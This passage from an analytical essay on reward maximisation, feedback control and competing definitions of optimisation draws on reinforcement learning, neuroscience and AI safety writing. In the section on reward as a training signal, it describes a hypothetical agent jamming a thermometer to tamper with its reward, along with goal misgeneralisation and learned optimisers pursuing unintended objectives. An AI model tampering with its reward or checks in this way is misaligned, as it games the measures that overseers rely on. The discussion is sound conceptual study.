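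Their main objection is to the single number. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company. Silver and his co-authors answer that a weighted combination of objectives is still one number, but weighted sums can miss good compromises. Take three heating plans, scored for comfort and for saving money:

| Plan | Comfort | Saving | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat all day | 10 | 0 | 5 |
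| Never heat | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Heat in the evening | 4 | 4 | 4 |

However the householder weights the two columns, one of the extreme plans scores at least 5 and the evening plan scores 4, so no weighted sum selects the evening plan. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores does select it, because the extreme plans then get 0. The difficulty here therefore comes from adding the scores, and a single number can still represent a preference for the evening plan. Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic preferences, under which no saving, however large, makes up for any loss of comfort. With a short list of plans, a large enough weight on comfort has the same effect, but when comfort and saving can both vary continuously, no single number can represent such preferences.

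Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals is harder to answer. An agent that sees only a total score cannot tell how much of it came from comfort and how much from saving. If the householder loses her job and starts to care more about the bills, the agent must learn again from new rewards. An agent that receives the two scores separately can learn about both all along and switch plans almost at once. Slime Mold Time Mold's governors have the same advantage, because each one learns separately what the levers do. But Vamplew and colleagues are still defending a form of reward maximisation, with several rewards instead of one.

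### Which goals can a reward express?

Bowling and colleagues work out what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then ask whether some "Markov" reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, would rank all policies in the same order as these preferences do. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

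Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity, which the householder's ranking of warm, cool and airy met. The third, independence, requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same coin toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is biased. The fourth, continuity, requires that if she ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate third, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.

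These four conditions, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, already allow a reward of sorts. One can define the reward for each step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. But working out that change may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. It holds that putting the same step in front of two histories must shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The utilities then obey

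utility of a step and what follows = reward for the step + γ × utility of what follows

Suppose that two possible futures are worth 10 and 4, and that the agent must first take a step with a reward of −1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. With that step included, the futures are worth 8 and 2.6, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of γ, from 6 to 5.4. γ may differ from step to step, because a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

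Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that dislike of risk can break the fifth condition. An agent receives 0 or 1 from a coin toss, then chooses a second amount of 0 or 1. Suppose the agent values a policy at its average total minus four times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, which gives 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of what it received from the toss, its total is always 1, which gives 1. The second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the result of the toss. No Markov reward makes this policy the best when the state leaves out that result, but once the designer adds it to the state, a reward for choosing the opposite amount is enough.

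Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a goal with no risk in it that still defeats every Markov reward. In one version, an agent moves back and forth between a left room and a right room, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer will accept any policy that presses red in exactly one of the rooms. Let the rewards be a for red and b for blue on the left, and c for red and d for blue on the right. One round, starting on the left, then brings these returns:

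| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Return per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | a + γd |
| blue | red | yes | b + γc |
| red | red | no | a + γc |
| blue | blue | no | b + γd |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy returns 10, the unacceptable ones average 10, so at least one of them returns 10 or more. Therefore, no choice of the four rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. According to Abel and colleagues, this holds for any discount factor and any way of moving between the two rooms.

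A designer who would be happy with one particular solution can reward red on the left and blue on the right. The difficulty arises only when she wants to express that either solution will do. She can do this too if the agent's state includes the last button it pressed, because she can then reward it for pressing the other one.

Such failures also occur in tasks that weren't contrived to produce them. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards failed to capture some of the sets. Rewards captured fewer sets when the policies within each set differed more. They also found that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where her agent will operate may therefore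 be unable to write the reward, even if her goal is clear. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express tasks in three further classes. One class is "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as the requirement that it always be able to return to its starting point.

More memory helps with the buttons and coins, but not with incomplete preferences. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency. A reward function has to assign a number to each, which fixes how many breakfasts are worth one walk. It therefore can't represent the householder who has no view on how an airy house compares with a cool one. Abel and his ​colleagues recommend keeping reward as one language for goals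 and looking for others.

### Dopamine as a teaching signal

The best evidence that brains learn from reward comes from dopamine. The bracketed term in the Q-learning formula is a reward prediction error, which measures how much better things turned out than the learner expected. If a monkey expects no juice and gets one unit, the error is +1. If it expects one unit, the error is 0 when the juice comes and −1 when it doesn't.

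In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons: the neurons fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light signalled juice, the burst came at the light instead, and the juice had little effect. When the expected juice did not arrive, firing dipped at the moment it was due. Computer scientists had written down the error term before anyone connected it with dopamine, so the match is stronger evidence than it would be if the formula had been fitted to the recordings afterwards.

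This evidence is more about how brains learn than about what they pursue. Vamplew and colleagues point out that dopamine is not reward itself, since a fully expected reward releases none. One teaching signal also doesn't imply one goal, because the same signal drives learning about food, water and company. They also cite work on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that seems to register how valuable an option is. It responds more strongly to food when the animal is hungry and to drink when the animal is thirsty. If this region values different rewards on a common scale, the weight it gives each one changes with the animal's needs. A reward maximiser can allow for that by including hunger in its state, but a model of the animal would still have to explain how the needs set the weights.

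A prediction error is also roughly what a control engineer means by an error, a difference that learning tends to bring to zero. Reward learning therefore contains a feedback loop, but the loop corrects forecasts. If a thirsty animal correctly predicts that it will get no juice, its prediction error is zero even though it is still thirsty.

Some dopamine signals do not involve reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose left or right according to a sound. In the tail of the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, dopamine followed an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse takes and the action it was likely to take. If a mouse goes left after a sound that has led it left only a fifth of the time, the error is 0.8. If it has almost always gone left after that sound,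 the error is close to 0. The signal strengthens the link between sound and action whether or not the mouse gets its water reward, so the mouse tends to repeat what it has done before.

Greenstreet and colleagues manipulated this signal and found that it contributes to learning. Their modelling showed that it could not produce reward-guided choices alone, because a learner that only reinforces repetition would also reinforce its mistakes. In their account, reward prediction errors first steer the mouse towards the correct side, and action prediction errors then turn that choice into a stable habit. The reward model still describes the first stage, but a well-practised mouse may be acting on an association that no longer contains any estimate of reward.

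Even the dopamine neurons that do encode reward prediction errors discount future reward at different rates. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset and colleagues found this by recording from mice in two tasks, and a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in the other. The standard model has a single discount factor, γ, for the whole agent. A brain with several needs a further rule for choosing when they favour different actions.

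### Muscles that keep their habits

Movement offers a direct test of optimality because muscles can share a task in many combinations. Theories of optimal control assume that the brain picks the combination with the least effort or variability. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012) tested this in *Muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal* by changing which combination was best.

Experimenters recorded the electrical activity of people's wrist muscles and fed it into a computer model that calculated the resulting force in real time. Participants used this simulated force to do the task, so the experimenters could alter a muscle's effect without touching the arm. In one condition, they simulated paralysis of a single muscle. Suppose a simplified wrist has two muscles that normally supply one unit of force each, and the second stops working. The most efficient solution is to double the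 first muscle's effort and relax the second. Participants instead tended to increase the activity of all their muscles, including ones that did not help, so they reached the required force but wasted effort.

The other manipulations gave similar results. When the simulation made one muscle's force unusually noisy, participants kept using that muscle, although relying on the others would have been more accurate. Real damage to a muscle did not change the pattern either. In a further test, the simulation used a forearm rotation different from the participant's actual one. People use different muscle patterns in different postures, and participants tended to keep the pattern that suited their real posture, although it was wrong for the task. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll conclude that the brain recalls coordination patterns that are good enough rather than computing the best one afresh.

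However, the participants did correct their force. They turned up a fixed pattern until the force was right, as a simple feedback loop would, so the result fits a controller acting on learned habits rather well. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the habits were originally learned through reward. They work well in an ordinary wrist, and many years of practice may have selected them for that reason. An experiment that lasts hours also cannot rule out that people would find the pattern that takes less effort after months with a paralysed muscle. The result does count against models in which the brain solves the optimisation problem for each movement. The tracking models that assume a trade-off between accuracy and effort can still describe how the whole hand moves, even if the muscles share the work inefficiently.

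### Trained by reward or aiming at reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward can shape a system's behaviour without making the system pursue reward. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's parameters, which strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Turner argues that this does not guarantee that the finished agent represents the reward or cares about it.

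In the heated room, a learner could end up with the best policy for that room, u = 0.9(20 − T) + 1, which doesn't include the reward. If the householder stops training and deletes the reward, the heater runs as before. When the cold front arrives and the room settles at 19 degrees, the deleted reward would be −1 at every step, but nothing in the policy responds to it.

AIXI is different because it chooses each action by predicting the reward that will follow. Suppose the room's reward is based on the thermometer reading, minus a small penalty for fuel use, and the agent can also jam the thermometer at 20. An agent that plans for reward will jam it if it foresees the result. Legg and Hutter note that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards would give itself the maximum at all times. The trained heating rule would jam the thermometer only if it had tried this during training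 and the reward had strengthened the habit. On Turner's argument, then, tampering is still possible, but it depends on what the agent tried and what it learned to represent.

Experiments can test whether an agent pursues reward by separating the reward from whatever accompanied it in training. Langosco and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin at the far right of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still play skilfully, but it had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin or the reward.

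Part of the disagreement is about the word "agent". Textbooks usually count the learning algorithm as part of the agent. Sutton and Barto, in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote in *Three Dogmas*, explain that a reinforcement learning agent is always trying to increase its reward and doesn't have to reach the maximum. That fairly describes a system that keeps learning, but Turner is talking about the policy that comes out of training, which may have stopped learning.

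Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise a related belief, which they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption: that a trained model actually satisfies the objective used to train it. They divide the shortfall into three errors, none of which can be negative:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises when the model cannot represent the best policy. A learner that can only adjust a proportional gain, with no constant supply of heat, will never hold the room at exactly 20 degrees. Estimation error comes from training on a limited sample of the world. A learner trained only at an outdoor temperature of 10 degrees lets the room settle at 19 in the cold front. Optimisation error remains when training stops early. If the learner has reached a constant of 0.9 instead of 1, the room settles at 19.9. The assumption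 holds only if all three errors are exactly zero, which never happens in practice.

As stated, the assumption is so strict that a room at 19.9 degrees violates it, though few engineers would object to so small an error. The size of the shortfall also doesn't show whether a model has the wrong objective or falls short of the right one. Maier and colleagues partly separate these cases. Approximation and optimisation errors leave the training objective unchanged, whereas a limited sample changes the objective the model learns from. Their example is a vision model that learned to recognise insects in natural photographs but may fail when the background is unusual, because it associates insects with leaves. More training on the same photographs would not correct this, since insects and leaves appear together in them and the association doesn't increase the training error.

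## What counts as optimisation?

The learning algorithm in the heated room tried many policies and settled on u = 0.9(20 − T) + 1. This policy doesn't try out or compare alternatives, yet it returns the room to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, and its actions are exactly those that maximise the reward. People can disagree about whether this heater optimises because "optimise" has at least three senses.

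As-if optimisation is behaviour that maximises some function, however the system produces it. Target-seeking optimisation is a system's tendency to reach a small set of states from many starting points despite disturbances. Search optimisation is a process that compares options by an explicit objective and selects the best it finds. The trained heater is both an as-if and a target-seeking optimiser, but only its training algorithm is a search optimiser.

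### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed a way to measure optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to say how large a set of outcomes is, which for a finite list can be simple counting. The score is then

bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

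Suppose a heating panel has ten on-off switches, and the householder ranks all 1,024 possible settings. If the installer leaves the panel on her eighth-best setting, 8 settings, including that one, are at least as good. 1,024 divided by 8 is 128, or 2 to the power of 7, so the installer achieved 7 bits of optimisation. The best setting would score 10 bits. An installer who flicked the switches at random would average about 1.4 bits, so a low score is weak evidence of optimisation.

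The score depends on the ranking and on the range of outcomes. Suppose a thermostat leaves a room at 21 degrees when the householder wants 20. The temperatures at least as good as 21 form a band 2 degrees wide, from 19 to 21. If all temperatures from 0 to 40 count as equally likely without a heater, that band is a twentieth of the range and the thermostat scores 4.3 bits. If the weather alone would have kept the room between 10 and 26, it scores 3 bits. If the householder instead wants the room as warm as possible, 21 degrees scores about 1 bit on the wider range. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the problem of choosing a range by asking what exactly "a million random tries" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, makes the choice explicit by assuming a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent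 does nothing or takes some standard action.

An improbably good outcome isn't always evidence of an optimiser, either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay supposes we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits of optimisation. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimiser being present, even though an outcome that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

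Yudkowsky adds the condition that something counts as an optimiser only if assuming it has a goal helps us predict it better than describing its mechanism would. If a coin always comes up heads, supposing that it wants to doesn't improve our predictions. The *Optimization* entry on the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, compares the chess program Stockfish with a ball rolling down a mountain. We can predict that Stockfish will win much more easily than we can predict its next move. The reverse is true of the ball, because we can use the local slope to predict where it will roll and which pit it will get stuck in. It therefore makes sense to regard Stockfish as more of an optimiser.

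This makes optimisation depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains like the moving parts of a machine and might not need to think of people as having goals. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan objects that such a definition breaks down for computer programs. Anyone with the source code can calculate mechanically what a program will do, and it would be odd if this meant the program was no longer optimising.

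### Flint's optimising systems

Filan also gives two counterexamples to a simpler definition, under which a system optimises any quantity that would be much lower if the system did not exist. A bottle cap keeps in water that would otherwise spill or evaporate. A liver keeps its owner alive and able to work, so his bank balance would be much lower without it. The definition therefore counts the cap as optimising the amount of water in the bottle and the liver as optimising the bank balance, which seems wrong.

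Alex Flint deals with both cases in *The ground of optimization* (2020) by looking at whole systems instead of parts. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify, because the water just stays where it is and a molecule that got out would have no tendency to return. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

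A tree does qualify as an optimising system, because it grows back towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch or even cuts through the base of the trunk. Flint points out that the tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. He thinks we go wrong in asking whether the liver is "the optimiser" because we expect such a division. The liver is a necessary part of a larger system, made up of the economy and a person who works for money, which tends towards a high bank balance for that person despite many obstacles.

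By this definition the unheated room is also an optimising system, since it returns to 10 degrees from any starting temperature. Flint accepts a similar case, a ball in a valley, as a weak form of optimisation. He separates weak from strong by robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. The cold front, for instance, disturbed the unheated room far more than the room with the proportional controller. He also measures retargetability, or how small a change can give the system a different target. Turning the dial is enough to retarget a thermostat, but the unheated room would need different weather.

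A later review of Flint's essay objects that it redescribes what mathematicians call an attractor and leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and that worrying about optimisation in general while ignoring this ability puts the risks from AI in the same class as pandemics and runaway global warming. This is a good argument against using Flint's definition to identify dangerous machines. It is less damaging to his account of optimisation, because he treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems. As the reviewer complains, however, he never explains what distinguishes these agents from the rest.

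### Search with an explicit objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal process, not its outward behaviour. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They note that even a bottle cap behaves as if it had the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but that knowing this is of no use. The optimiser was the person who designed the cap by searching for something that would hold water in a bottle.

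Hubinger and colleagues apply the same test to neural networks. The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of the network, but an image classifier it produces generally is not. A network could, however, learn to run its own search, with an objective that no programmer specified. The researchers worry that such a network might remain competent in unfamiliar conditions while pursuing the wrong objective.

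They use evolution as an analogy. It produced plants, which follow inherited heuristics, and humans, who also plan and can therefore do things with no precedent in evolutionary history, such as building computers. They assume that a system that searches will push the world in a coherent direction, but admit in a footnote that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

### Selection and control

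In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski replied that this definition excludes powerful systems that never search, such as plants. He splits optimisation into selection and control. A selection process can try any option, find out how good it is, and discard it if it is bad, because only the final choice counts. For example, an engineer is selecting when she simulates a thermostat with fifty different gains and installs the best one. A bad gain does no harm during the search, because only a simulated room swings between too hot and too cold.

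A control process gets one attempt in the world and cannot go back. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only once, and every turn it takes affects where it can still go. His "control" is broader than feedback control. It includes a chess program playing a match, because the program can't take back a move, although it has no setpoint and no error to reduce.

Optimisation is easier to measure in selection than in control. In selection, the options and the objective are explicit, so we can compare the final choice with a random one. In control, only one course of events takes place, and we have to imagine the others. The thermostat that scored either 3 or 4.3 bits is typical, because someone had to decide what the room would have done without it.

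Most capable systems combine selection and control. A chess program controls the game by selecting among moves on an internal board, where mistakes waste only computing time. We can judge its search by how good the chosen move is according to its own model, and its control by whether it wins. Selection also often produces controllers, as when engineers train a robot in simulation or evolution shapes an animal. Even search involves some control, since a good search algorithm must choose which option to examine next and can't recover the time it spends on a poor one.

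Demski looks for an exact boundary between selection and control and finds exceptions to each candidate. One candidate is that only selection gets perfect feedback on every option, but much of machine learning searches with noisy estimates, and a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller. Another is that in control, earlier choices change the later ones. But someone choosing between slot machines with fixed odds never changes those odds, and Demski still calls this control, because every pull wins or loses real money. The candidate he likes best is that selection cares only about the end result and control about performance along the way, but natural selection has no final result. He also considers whether the two are different ways of analysing a system instead of different kinds of system, and concludes that he is still somewhat confused.

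A machine of one design can also imitate a machine of another. Suppose we replace the formula in the heated room with a planner. At each step, the planner tries 401 values of u in a simple model of the room and picks the one that brings the predicted temperature closest to 20. Apart from a little rounding, it supplies the same heat as the formula. So we learn less about a system's behaviour than we might hope from knowing whether it searches. The distinction is more useful as a reminder of how many kinds of system are possible than for predicting what a given one will do.

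### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five systems. The column on bits shows whether treating the system as an optimiser helps us predict it, which is Yudkowsky's condition for using his measure.

| System | As-if | Worth measuring in bits? | Target-seeking | Search | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | yes, trivially | no, "a rigid lid" predicts as much | no | no | neither |
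| Thermostat | yes | hardly, its rule is simple | yes, with its room | no | control |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | yes | somewhat, unless we know its chemistry | yes | no | control |
| Chess engine | yes | yes | yes, against opponents it can beat | yes | control, by means of selection |
| Person | yes | yes | yes | some of the time | control, partly by means of selection |

Under every definition, the chess engine and the person are optimisers at least some of the time, while the bottle cap is one only under the as-if sense. The definitions disagree about the thermostat and the bacterium, which reach their targets from many starting points without needing to compare plans. A designer who says her agent does not optimise may mean that it doesn't search, and a critic who disagrees may mean that it reliably reaches its target, both of which are true of a thermostat.

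A commenter on Filan's post takes a more radical view of the bacterium, that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how a thing works. He compares bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which also travel along a gradient, grow, divide and disappear, though nobody credits them with goals because the physics is familiar. A reply gives the counterexample of a standard algorithm for choosing between uncertain options, which a programmer can understand completely and reproduce at will, but which still seems to be an optimisation algorithm. The reply is convincing for search, where the code compares options, but it doesn't settle whether the bacterium is more of an optimiser than the bubble.

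### Attempts at a formal definition

Optimisation has no generally accepted definition, as the research group Dovetail says in its wiki page *Defining optimization*. Dovetail counts finding one among its core research problems. For now, its page *Optimization* describes an optimising system as one whose states move up a given ordering over time. The weakness of this definition is that, for any sequence of events, someone can invent an ordering that it moves up. Dovetail doesn't regard this as a serious threat but expects a good definition to deal with it. The group is also willing to count every attractor as an optimiser, even boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class.

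McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, define as-if optimisation precisely. They describe a system only by the probability of each output given all inputs and outputs so far, then pair it with an environment and a goal that may be achieved at any step. The system is optimal for that environment and goal if no other system has a better chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that a system is the *only* optimal one for some environment and goal exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves an output to chance. A thermostat that always responds to the same history in the same way is therefore the only optimal system for some environment and goal, while one that chooses randomly between two settings can at best tie with others.

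When people call something an agent, they clearly don't mean that it is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues stress that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as pursuing a goal, and they doubt that anyone could tell agents from non-agents by their outward behaviour, even in principle.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. On that measure, a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by assuming it is trying to reach cheese as well as it can. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random wandering is then as good as any plan for reaching the hole, so we cannot tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it wants to get there. An experimenter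 could avoid this problem by moving the mouse to a maze where its choices affect the outcome.

Their point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to end its hunger. Swapping the cheese for a different food would rule out some of these goals, but finer ones always remain. A second mouse adds another problem, since each animal's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, and cannot be considered objective. That follows for the exact content of a goal, but less clearly for coarser judgements, such as whether the mouse responds to cheese at all.

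Others look for an objective criterion in dynamics or physics. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies the creatures in a computer simulation called Lenia, which are patterns that maintain their own shape. It takes up Heylighen's proposal, close to Flint's, that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances fail to push it out of its basin of attraction. On this account, a Lenia creature's goal would be to persist. Whether the basin's geometry is enough for a general measure "remains open".

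*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, 2025) starts from the fact that the basic laws of physics are reversible. An optimiser brings many possible starting states to the same outcome, but under reversible laws the difference between those states has to survive somewhere. Suppose a switch may be on or off, and an agent makes sure it is on. This removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, which may have moved into the surroundings as waste heat or into the agent's memory as a record of the switch's earlier state. If the agent already had that record, it can use it to set the switch without adding disorder anywhere else.

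Daniel C measures the information in a physical state by the length of the shortest program that can produce it, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. The agent's capacity to optimise then depends on its amount of free memory and what it already knows, rather than on an observer's beliefs. This removes one source of subjectivity from measurements in bits but leaves open which end states count as the target.

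### A matter of degree or a mechanism?

Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier halfway down a valley stops a ball rolling to the bottom, but a capable robot carrying the ball there would lift it over. Systems between these two cope with progressively more obstacles, and there is no point in the series at which optimisation begins. An answer on LessWrong to *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* agrees and applies the idea to AI. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays to win from any position. A language model without further training is less of an optimiser, because a different prompt can lead it to a completely different outcome.

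Search can also be a matter of degree. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" (2023) contrasts direct optimisation, which works out the best response when it is time to act, with amortised optimisation, which evaluates a function learned earlier. The planner in the heated room is an example of direct optimisation, and the formula is an example of amortised optimisation. The post treats these as two ends of a spectrum and describes humans as a hybrid.

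The case for a sharp mechanism is mostly practical. Filan wants to tell from a program's source code whether it optimises, because one purpose of a definition is to avoid running programs that optimise dangerously. Testing for robustness requires running the program, or at least simulating it well. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* likewise defines a utility maximiser by its structure, as an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by contrast, concerns only an agent's choices.

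The mechanism also matters when circumstances change. Suppose the householder now wants 17 degrees and changes 20 to 17 in both heaters. The planner brings the room to 17, but the formula brings it to 17.3 because its other constant, the 1, was right only for the old setpoint. If she also connects an outdoor thermometer to the planner's model, the planner can respond to a cold front at once, while the formula has no input for the reading. The two heaters behaved alike before these changes, so a record of past temperatures would not have revealed the difference.

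Nobody has a reliable way to recognise the mechanism. Filan later wrote that, as far as he knew, no one had developed the definition his post asked for. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss one attempt by Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier on the internal activity of models, some of which had learned from sparse feedback and others from dense feedback. Xu and Rivera treated sparse feedback as the mark of goal-directedness. Such a classifier can find more systems like its examples, but someone has to decide beforehand which examples have goals.

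The line is easier to see in simple programs. An engineer could shorten the planner's list from 401 values of u to 40, then to two, "heat" and "don't heat". The room would be less comfortable each time, but the planner would still compare predicted temperatures and pick the best one. With only one value on the list, it would have nothing to compare.

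## Can every controller be described as a maximiser?

Every controller maximises something if we may choose any objective that fits its behaviour. If we restrict the objectives, for instance to those that depend only on discomfort and fuel, some controllers do not maximise any of them, including some that work well.

Flipping a sign turns any minimiser into a maximiser, as Byrnes pointed out. It matters more whether the objective has a best value. A heater's squared error, (T − 20)², cannot fall below 0, so once the room is at 20 degrees the heater cannot do better, even if we call it a maximiser. Now suppose a program minimises the electricity bill of a household that sells solar power to the grid. Every extra panel lowers the bill, eventually below zero, and the bill has no lowest value, so the program can always do better.

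Slime Mold Time Mold's distinction between minimisers and maximisers is really one between bounded and unbounded objectives, and a reward can be either kind.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a model animal that is a controller and a reward maximiser at once. Each of its needs, such as glucose or body temperature, has a current value h and a setpoint h*. A single number, the drive, measures how far the animal is from all its setpoints together:

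drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive of an animal with only one need is the square of its deviation. A meal that reduces a deviation of 5 to 4 then lowers the drive by 9, from 25 to 16, while a meal that reduces a deviation of 2 to 1 lowers it by only 3. The same food is therefore worth more to a hungrier animal. A strong need also makes it less valuable to meet a weaker one. If the animal whose hunger falls from 2 to 1 also has a thirst of 5, the meal lowers its drive by just 0.3. This agrees with experiments in which one strong need suppresses interest in the others.

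The reward for each step is the drive before it minus the drive after it. If an animal's drive goes from 0.75 to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0, its rewards are 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.75, which is the first drive minus the last. This always holds when rewards are undiscounted, because the sum is telescoping, meaning that each drive in between is added once and subtracted once.

An animal whose drive climbs from 0.75 to 2 and then 5 before dropping to 0 receives −1.25 − 3 + 5, which is also 0.75. An undiscounted reward maximiser has no reason to prefer the short path, although a drive of 5 might kill a real animal. Discounting changes this. With a discount factor γ below 1, and a path that ends at the setpoint, the sum becomes

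return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The animal cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it gets the highest return by making the bracket as small as possible. The bracket is the discounted sum of its deviations from the setpoint. At γ = 0.9, the short path returns 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.682, and the detour returns 0.75 − 0.1 × 6.5 = 0.1. For this animal, maximising reward and staying close to the setpoint are the same goal.

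The proof assumes that the path ends at the setpoint. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, extends it to paths that end anywhere by adding a penalty for the final drive. Over short periods, this penalty can mean that the path with the least discounted deviation doesn't have the highest return. For example, if two animals start with a drive of 0.75, one might have a drive of 0.1 at each of the next three steps, and the other 0.4, 0 and 0. The first has the smaller discounted deviation, 0.27 compared with 0.40, but the second has the higher return, 0.71 compared with 0.65. The penalty shrinks as the period lengthens, so it hardly matters over a lifetime. Metoyer's equation also shows that no policy can have a return greater than the starting drive, though in his experiments learners that could reset their own needs mostly failed at their task.

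Keramati and Gutkin also suggest that animals discount the future because seeking reward would not otherwise keep them stable. But this follows from rewarding the animal for *changes* in its drive. If its reward were minus the drive itself at every step, like the −(T − 20)² in the heated room, the total reward would be −7 for the detour and −0.7 for the short path, even without discounting. Their argument therefore explains discounting only if brains calculate reward the way they propose.

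The result applies to Slime Mold Time Mold's governors, each of which is in effect a Keramati and Gutkin animal with a single need. As long as it discounts future rewards, a governor is both a feedback controller and a reward maximiser. The two models still differ in how they treat the whole animal, because Slime Mold Time Mold keep the errors separate until the governors vote, while Keramati and Gutkin combine them into one drive from the start.

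### What learning adds to a thermostat

A thermostat reacts to the temperature it measures, but animals also respond to changes that have not happened yet. In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive signal each day for eight days, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The rats' temperature fell clearly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over the eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the signal without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves before the ethanol arrived.

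Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in a simulation. After the signal, the simulated animal could warm itself or do nothing. It learned to warm itself because doing so led to a smaller deviation once the ethanol took effect. The older theory of allostasis also allows for anticipation, by letting a predicted need shift the setpoint, but Keramati and Gutkin read it as covering only reflexes such as shivering. They predict that an animal can also learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth after a signal that cold is coming.

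They propose another experiment to distinguish their model from plain negative feedback. An animal presses a lever for 1 gram of food during the first hour and, without warning, for 0.125 grams during the second. A simple controller presses whenever its reserves fall below the setpoint, so it would switch immediately from a steady low rate of pressing to a steady high one. An animal that learns as their model does would still expect a full gram. It would wait as long as usual, get too little food, and press several times in a row until its reserves recovered, then settle into a steady rate. The experiment would show whether an animal uses learned expectations, though a controller that also stored an expected portion size might produce the same burst.

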